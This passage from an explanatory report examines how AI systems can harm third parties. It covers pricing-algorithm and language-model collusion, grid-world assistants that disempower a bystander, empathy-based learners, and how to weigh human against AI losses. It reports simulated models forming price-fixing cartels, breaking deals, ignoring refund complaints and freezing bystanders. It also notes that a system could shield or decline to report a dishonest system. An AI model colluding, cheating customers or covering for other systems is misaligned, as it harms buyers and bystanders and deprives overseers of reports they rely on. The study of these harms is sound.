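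Older learning algorithms mostly did compete in that market. Leaving out UCB, a method that often kept prices high, 20 of 21 pairings ended at competitive prices after ten million periods. But pairs that learned only from their own profits took a median of about 600,000 periods to get there, or 68 years for a shop that changes its price every hour. A proof or simulation showing that sellers eventually reach the equilibrium therefore does little to show that buyers are protected in the meantime.

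Language models can also divide a market instead of sharing it. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that could each sell several products tended to split the products between them. The paper is the closest match to the running example, since its sellers choose quantities.

There is less evidence from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms raised margins only when all local competitors had adopted them. This fits the idea that collusion needs similar sellers, but the study concerns older software. Firms have only recently begun using language models for pricing, so there is little public data.

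Models that can talk to each other may collude more readily. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has models run simulated vending machine businesses. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which three models could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

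Breaking that agreement set back the other machines and presumably saved customers money. Other misconduct in the test hurt customers directly. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 made a record profit partly by ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. These results come from simulations, and models may behave differently in a live business.

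### An assistant, its user and a bystander

Unlike buyers, who deal with the sellers, a bystander can be harmed by a system without ever interacting with it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI assistant that helps one person while someone else shares the room.

They measure harm to the bystander as a loss of empowerment, which is how much a person's actions influence where things end up. Formally, the empowerment of person i in state s is

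E_i(s) = I(A_i; S_H | S_0 = s),

the mutual information between the person's actions A_i over the next H steps and the state S_H at the end of them. It is the amount that knowing the actions would tell an observer about the outcome. Suppose a person picks one of four directions at random, and each leads to a different square. The outcome then carries 2 bits of information about the choice. If boxes block two of the directions, so that choosing either leaves the person where they were, empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four, it is zero.

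Bystander disempowerment is the difference

D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant),

where J_B adds up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, discounting later steps. A positive D_B means that the trained assistant leaves the bystander with less influence than the reference assistant would. In the experiments, the reference is an assistant that acts uniformly at random.

Each test took place on a 5-by-5 grid with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earned a point whenever they reached their goal, which then moved. The assistant trained either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four capability levels.

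| What the assistant can do | Raising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander ranged from 27% to 96%, and greater capability did not always increase it. The choice of objective made no significant difference for the assistants with bodies, but it made a large difference for those that could move any box.

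The two assistants differed most when they had the power to freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise around the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment by assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them.

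In the layouts with the most disempowerment, the assistants with bodies mostly got in the bystander's way. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and waited inside.

In a third case, whether the assistant harmed the bystander depends on the baseline. The bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant could move any box but left that one in place, because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. An assistant that did nothing would also have left the bystander trapped. The omission counts as harm because the baseline is an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes move the box by accident.

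Other features of the study make the percentages hard to apply to real rooms. The layouts were atypical because the generator put the user where boxes could trap them. The definition also counts any drop in empowerment, however small. An assistant equally likely to help or hinder the bystander would score about 50%, and most of the percentages in the table are not far from that, though the 96% is much harder to attribute to chance.

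The study also estimates a simpler quantity than the one it defines. The program tries each possible next move for a person, has everyone act at random until three steps have passed, and records where the person ends up. The estimate therefore reflects how the assistant has arranged the room, but not how it would respond to the person's next move. The study does this because the simulated people always take the shortest route to their goals, so their actions hardly vary, and the definition taken literally would give them almost no empowerment to lose.

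As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 further layouts in which people had to fetch a key before entering their goals. The original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly lowered the user's reward and raised the bystander's. The sum weighted the two people equally, but Yang and colleagues say that nothing in the problem determines what the weights should be.

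The people in these tests follow fixed policies. A real bystander might complain, walk round the box or learn to avoid the room, which could reduce the harm or hide it.

### When nobody knows what the person wants

An assistant can protect people's empowerment without knowing their goals, but empowerment doesn't measure how good or bad the outcomes are. A buyer in the market can buy or not buy, and the two choices lead to different outcomes at any price, so the buyer has 1 bit of empowerment whether the price is 1/3 or 1/2. By this measure, a cartel that raises the price does buyers no harm. Empowerment can also fall when someone is well served. A lift that took people to the right floor whichever button they pressed would leave them with no influence over where they went.

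Another option is to protect people's prospects for a range of possible goals. AUP does this indirectly, through auxiliary goals for the system itself, and *Be Considerate* does it with a list of value functions that others might have. The second method would detect the cartel if the list included wanting cheap goods, but it doesn't protect interests that the list leaves out.

A system can also assume that others want what it wants. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, build this into a learner called Empathic DQN, which takes its inspiration from the golden rule. The learner has one network that estimates its own future reward, Q, in the usual way. It then imagines swapping places with another agent and uses the same network to estimate how good the swapped position would be. A further network, which chooses the actions, trains towards

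β · (the learner's own return) + (1 − β) · γ · max_a Q(s_swapped, a),

where the learner's own return is its reward plus its discounted estimate of what follows, and s_swapped is the next state with the two agents' positions exchanged. The number β is a selfishness weight. At 1, the learner ignores the other agent, and at 0 it considers only what it takes to be the other's reward.

In one experiment, a robot earned a point for every step it stayed in working order in a room with a wandering cat. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. A selfish robot did well by harming the cat, since that removed the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly and survived for less time, but they harmed the cat less often because they had learned from their own collisions that being hit was bad.

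In another experiment, a robot and a simulated human collected nine batteries. The first battery was worth 1 point to whoever took it, the next 0.9, and so on. The robot left more for the human as β fell. The split was most equal at β = 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot got fewer batteries than the human.

Bussmann and colleagues assume nothing about how the other agent learns, or whether it learns at all, so the method applies to people and animals. They do assume that the other agent's rewards resemble the robot's. That is reasonable for collisions, but a robot may find it rewarding to plug itself into a wall socket, and a cat would not. They suggest projecting only negative rewards, or letting others signal when the robot has guessed their rewards wrongly. The program also gave their robot the cat's position even when the cat was out of view, information a real robot would lack.

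Projection works best for parties that resemble the system, and these are likely to be other AI systems. In the market, a seller can easily imagine being the other seller, because both want profit. If each gave the other's imagined profit equal weight, they would settle at the point that maximizes their joint profit. But neither has ever bought anything, so its estimates don't cover what it is like to be a buyer.

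| Method | What it requires | Price rises from 1/3 to 1/2 | Assistant freezes a bystander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empowerment | The person's possible actions and their results | No harm | Harm |
| A list of possible goals | A list that includes the person's real goal | Harm, if the list includes cheap goods | Harm, if the goal requires moving |
| The system's own rewards | Experience of a similar position | No harm, if the system has never been a buyer | Harm, if being stuck has cost the system reward |

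When people can say what they want, asking them is probably better than using any of these methods. The methods are most useful for bystanders whom nobody has asked, or for checking a model of someone's wishes that may be wrong.

### People who adapt slowly

People do respond to AI systems, so it may be wrong to treat them as fixed. They may just learn more slowly than AI systems do. If so, damage to learning applies to people too, although a one-step measure will include little of it. At the joint-profit point, for example, damage to seller 2's learning made up about a sixth of the total harm when its step size was 0.1, but only 2% when its step size was 0.01.

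Slow learners lose mainly because their policy stays wrong for longer. Suppose a person runs seller 2 and adjusts its output with a step size of 0.01, while an AI system runs seller 1 and moves to its most profitable output every round. They start at the joint-profit point. The AI system immediately produces 0.375 and earns 0.141, and the person's profit drops to 0.094. The person then closes only 1.5% of the remaining distance to the equilibrium each round.

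Both end up at 1/3 and earn 1/9, as two equally fast learners would, so a test that compares only where learning ends would show no difference between the two cases. But while they are learning, the person earns 1.04 less in total than at the equilibrium profit, a loss of more than nine rounds' worth, and the AI system earns 1.91 more. If both had learned with a step size of 0.1, neither would ever have earned less than 1/9.

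Adapting quickly can also hurt the AI system. If the person notices that it always moves to its best response, they can produce 1/2 and wait for it to cut its output to 1/4. The person then earns 1/8 and the AI system 1/16. A LOLA seller imposed the same outcome on a naive one, but here the person does the shaping.

Experiments give mixed results on how much slower people are. In a set of repeated games in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), people took an average of 5.4 rounds to recover after an opponent changed strategy, and AI players took 3.7. But people were the more reliable learners in the coordination game of *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026), where only they improved their success rate with all five types of partner. Most of the AI players became faster but less successful, or more successful but slower. In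 *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) report that people and machines that adapt to each other can reach the equilibria that game theory predicts.

A system that helps people may also have less reason to teach slow learners. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models an assistant that can give a person information that helps right away or information that teaches them more. The slower the person learns, the more the assistant must value future benefits for teaching to be worthwhile. An assistant that gives future benefits little weight could therefore keep a slow learner dependent on it even while improving each of their decisions.

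People's standards can shift as well as their behaviour. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulate games between AI systems that maximize expected reward and people who follow prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics. In prospect theory, people judge an outcome o against a reference point r:

v(o) = (o − r)^0.88 if o is at least r, and −2.25 · (r − o)^0.88 if it is lower.

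By typical estimates, a loss feels 2.25 times as large as an equal gain. If a price rise is reversed before buyers get used to it, they are back where they started and have felt a loss and no gain. If the higher price lasts, their reference point may move until that price no longer feels like a loss, although they are still paying 1/6 more than they would in a competitive market. Counting only felt losses would therefore miss the continuing harm from a cartel that keeps its prices high for long enough.

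Preferences can change too. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) criticizes current alignment methods for representing people's preferences as static. Suppose a product is worth 0.3 to a shopper, who won't pay the price of 1/3. A sales agent then persuades the shopper that it is worth 0.5, so the shopper buys it. The shopper gains 0.17 according to the new preference but loses 0.03 according to the old one.

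For a pricing system with an altered reward function, the aims of the firm behind it provided a standard for judging harm. When a shopper's preference changes, no one else's aims can serve as that standard. The best available evidence for whether to use the old or new preference is probably how the change came about. If the agent supplied true facts about the product, the new preference is the better guide, and if it lied or wore the shopper down, the old one is. Telling these cases apart requires a record of the conversation as well as the purchase.

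### Whose setbacks come first

Stopping an AI system that misbehaves also sets back its objective. If a regulator breaks up the cartel, each seller loses 1/72. If an operator switches off an agent that is cheating customers, the agent loses all the reward it would have earned. The definitions count these losses as harm, just as they count a loss to a person. A system trained never to harm other systems would then have a reason to protect a dishonest one, or at least not to report it.

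Adding up all the gains and losses gives the right answer in the cartel case, since the buyers gain 7/72 and the sellers lose 2/72 between them. But any sum of rewards depends on the units. If engineers multiplied both sellers' rewards by ten, the sellers' losses would be 20/72 and the sum would favour the cartel. Copying a system could have the same effect if each copy's losses counted separately.

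One solution is to give people a separate weight. The buyers' gains would need a weight of about 2.9 to outweigh the sellers' losses if the rewards were multiplied by ten, and 29 if they were multiplied by a hundred. Any fixed weight can therefore fail if someone later changes the reward function, so this solution also needs a cap on how much the systems' rewards can count.

Strict priority avoids this problem. The decision-maker compares options by their effect on people and considers the systems' objectives only to break ties, so no reward to a system, however large, can outweigh a loss to a person. But exact ties are rare, so the systems' objectives would almost never count, and a trivial convenience for one person could justify ruining the work of a thousand systems. A threshold is more practical, giving people priority only when a person stands to lose more than a set amount.

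Giving people priority over AI systems doesn't settle conflicts among people, and many setbacks to AI systems are also setbacks to people. A seller's reward is only a number in a program, but the seller's profit belongs to a firm with owners and employees. If buyers had strict priority over everyone else in the market, the price would be zero and the firms would earn nothing. A regulator can disregard only losses to the system's own objective, so the owners' losses still count. Whether the owners were entitled to a cartel's profits is a question about rights, which can't be settled using V_1.
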